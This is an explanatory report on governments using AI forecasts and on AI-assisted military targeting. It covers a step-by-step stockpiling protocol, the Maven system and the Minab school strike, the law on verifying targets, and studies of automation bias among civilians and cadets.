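Forecasting errors are more dangerous when many governments rely on the same AI system. A country that underestimates an epidemic may be able to borrow drugs from its neighbours, but if they used the same forecast, they may run short too. Spiro found no sign that AI errors had spread to forecasters on Metaculus, but the test was too small to rule it out, and those forecasters are more skilled than most officials.

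### What governments already do

The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, which forecasts political violence up to six months ahead. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted another system, VIEWS. Both were built specifically to predict conflict, so the results for general language models are little evidence of how accurate these two systems are.

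RAND, a US think tank, completed a newer AI system in February 2026. The system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, a higher estimate than many experts would have given. People normally check such forecasts before they go to a government agency, but nobody had checked this one.

The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, has also sought a report on machine-assisted forecasting. Neither source describes a decision that an AI forecast changed.

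No government appears to have published specific guidance on when officials may rely on a language model's forecast of world events, and general rules fit this use poorly. Canada's directive covers administrative decisions about people, so it would not normally apply to decisions about a national stockpile. The US memorandum M-25-21 might apply if the forecast were a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects safety.

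### A protocol for one decision

Suppose a new strain of bird flu has infected a few people, and a health ministry must decide in January whether to buy antiviral drugs. It could follow the steps below. Evidence supports some of them, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a ministry.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Write a question with a clear answer | Necessary for scoring |
| Fix the decision threshold first | Proposal based on decision theory |
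| Combine several different forecasts | Good evidence on short-run questions |
| Log the forecasts and the decision | Proposal |
| Score the forecasts later | Feedback has improved calibration in other fields |

A forecasting question might be whether the national laboratory's 31 August report will show that it confirmed at least 1,000 human infections between 1 February and 31 July. The question should name a backup source in case the laboratory stops counting infections. Officials should check the wording themselves. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that AI systems still write ambiguous questions and sometimes assume that data exist when they do not.

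Next, the ministry sets the threshold. If the drugs cost €30 million and would prevent €600 million of harm in an epidemic, the threshold is 30/600, or 5%. The €600 million estimate should come from clinical trials and epidemiologists, because AI forecasts are least proven at predicting what an action would achieve. If these sources only narrow the estimate to between €300 million and €1.2 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 2.5%.

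The ministry then collects forecasts from people and systems that have not seen each other's answers. Suppose two AI systems say 3% and 4%, a team of human forecasters says 8%, and an epidemiological model says 9%. If the ministry used only the AI forecasts, it would not buy. But the two AI systems probably share errors. If the ministry counts them as one source, the average of the three sources is about 7%, and it should buy.

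The ministry must choose these weights before it sees the forecasts, or an official could pick whichever weights give the answer they prefer. It should also decide in advance how many times to run each system, since someone could otherwise repeat a forecast until the result was on the side of 5% they wanted. If the sources disagree widely, officials should find out whether one forecast is based on a relevant fact the others missed or on a misreading of the question. When the result is close to the threshold, a small payment to reserve the drugs might be better than either buying them or doing nothing.

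The log should contain the question, the threshold, every forecast (including runs that officials discarded), the version of each model, and the reasons for the decision. Without the model version, a later team could not tell whether a good record belonged to the model it was using or to one the supplier had since replaced.

One outcome cannot show whether the forecasts were good, just as it cannot for a single patient's risk score, so unused drugs would not prove that buying them was a mistake. The ministry could learn more by checking forecasts of many smaller outbreaks. If the AI system gave each of 200 events a 5% chance and 20 happened, twice as many as expected, the ministry would have reason to think the forecasts were too low. It should also score a simple alternative, such as the base rate, to see whether the AI system is more accurate.

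Even a good record of forecasting small outbreaks would be limited evidence that a model can forecast a pandemic. The ministry could therefore keep a minimum stock regardless of the forecasts, and use them only to decide when to buy more.

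## How are predictions governed in military targeting?

Acting on a wrong prediction can do more harm in military targeting than in health planning, where a ministry may buy drugs it never uses. An armed force that acts on a wrong prediction about a building may kill everyone inside, and no appeal can undo those deaths.

### What a targeting system predicts

Software that helps choose targets can predict that a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher, that a building belongs to a certain military unit, or that destroying one target would help the operation more than destroying another. The legal question is whether the object or person is a lawful target. Under the laws of war, a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A person must generally be a combatant or a civilian taking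 a direct part in the fighting. Software that correctly identifies who built a barracks may still misidentify who uses it now, and its current use affects whether attacking it is lawful.

Even a low error rate can produce many false targets. Suppose a program searches 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. If it finds 90 of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, more than half of the 189 buildings it flags are civilian.

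The main US targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, and that it identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the final target list, which also depends on other intelligence and on people.

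A proposed target passes through a series of steps that the military calls the "kill chain", which has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so a mistake in the intelligence can reach every later reviewer unchanged. A lawyer who sees "naval facility" on the screen can judge whether a naval facility is a lawful target, but may have no way to tell that the building is a school.

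### How many targets can people check?

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared targets in advance and many people worked at once, so nobody had to check each target in 86 seconds. The quality of the review depends on how many qualified people shared the work and when they started.

If a careful check takes one person two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 167 people. Twenty people working one such shift a day would need a little over eight days. If they had only one shift, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target.

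A targeting team of 20 is realistic. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on a US Army corps that used Maven with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were support staff who may never have checked whether a target was lawful. But a team of 20 has little time to check targets unless commanders limit their number.

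### The duty to verify

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they doubt whether a school serves a military purpose, they must presume that it doesn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds all states.

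"Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty therefore sets no minimum review time or software accuracy. The time available for a decision may range from seconds for a ship's crew under missile attack to weeks for the planners of a war's first day.

Feasibility is harder to judge when the attacker has created the time pressure. A force that can properly check only 600 targets before its chosen date could strike 600 instead of 1,000, or wait. Its commanders might reply that a smaller attack would let the enemy hit back. The law lets them consider this, but they have to justify accepting a higher risk to civilians.

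### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. The directive does not define one appropriate level for every weapon or require a person to approve each strike.

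*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Defense Department's directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Maven recommends targets to people and is not itself a weapon, so the directive does little to control how users check Maven's output. A missile that fully complies with the directive may still hit a school if someone gives it the wrong coordinates.

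On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and then review it every year. In mid-August, the official list in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still showed the 2023 version. There appears to be no public report of a new version since then, though the Pentagon does not announce every policy change.

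In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

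Suppliers can also try to limit how their models are used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the military to agree by contract not to use them in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. Such an agreement would not have stopped the military from using Claude to rank targets for people to approve.

### What the United States and China said

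Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers AI in general and sets no rule for targeting.

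A written version of Bessent's wording would still be weak, because an officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets with one click would count as involved in the decision. A useful agreement would have to specify what the officer must know and check, and each country would need a way to tell whether the other was complying.

### Automation bias in a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

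People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow a model, while greater familiarity may make them more selective.

These rates count all changed answers, whether or not the change was a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. Among those who did badly in practice, people with more background in AI also used the advice better. The share of changes that corrected an error rather than creating one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

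Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences. The cadets were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but this description made little difference to the public.

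Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study could not separate its effect from other differences between the groups. The researchers had also surveyed the public three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the total seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the person already agreed with it. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a problem when the AI gives no warning, a failure that may have mattered more in Iran.

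### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017 and that it had a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school also had its own website.

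The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. Officials involved told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

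The officials also blamed the pace of planning. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to settle the targets, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. If Maven flagged nothing, these staff may have taken that as a sign that the record was sound, much as some breast-screening readers seem to have been reassured when an AI marked nothing on a scan.

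The Pentagon had also made cuts of roughly 90% to the teams that help prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not cover. A military could reduce this risk by testing whether staff know which checks the software performs.

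In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, but international courts could eventually use it. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

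### What nobody outside the investigation knows

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, it is unclear what that person saw or how long they took to decide.

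The role of any particular model is also unknown. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The public does not know whether a language model or an older kind of program ranked the school, or whether the site reached the top of the list mainly because people had already marked it as important.

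Former military officials told the news site Semafor that the people who had supplied outdated data were to blame, not AI. The outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI. But Maven could have contributed if its speed left staff less time to check the data or if they wrongly believed that Maven did this for them. To estimate its effect, investigators would need to know how often staff had caught similar mistakes when planning was slower.

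A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). It matters which of them answers for an error, because an officer who had 14 minutes and a screen that showed a naval facility could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions about staffing, databases and pace that more senior people had made.

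### Can these tools improve verification?

Software could have helped prevent the Minab strike. A program that searched both intelligence systems might have found the analyst's 2019 note, and one that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the playground. Since the strike, Palantir has added a tool to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool has caught some anomalies, but there are no published figures on how many it misses.

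People can also make fatal mistakes by ignoring a system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The case against these tools is that armed forces may use the time saved to strike more targets. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they think the software has already checked. A screen that combines many sources can make a claim look well supported even if several of those sources rely on the same outdated record. A lawyer who receives a finished legal justification may check its reasoning but never question the facts it starts from.

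Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites, and a full two-hour check would catch nine of them. A new tool flags eight of the ten, along with 50 military targets. The tool's effect depends on how commanders use it.

| Use of the tool | Staff time | Civilian sites left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, full check of all 1,000 targets | 2,000 hours | 1 |
| Full check of flagged targets only | 116 hours | 2 |
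| Same method, but with 2,000 targets | 232 hours | 4 |
| Tool, then full check of everything it did not flag as well | 2,000 hours | About 0.2 |

The table is based on the assumptions that staff recognise every civilian site the tool flags, and that they find the sites it misses as often as they would without it. Automation bias could make the second assumption false. A military could test this by adding sites with known histories to training exercises, including former bases that now house schools or clinics, and recording how many civilian sites its staff identify with and without the tool. It could then limit the number of targets to what its staff can check as accurately as they did in the exercises.
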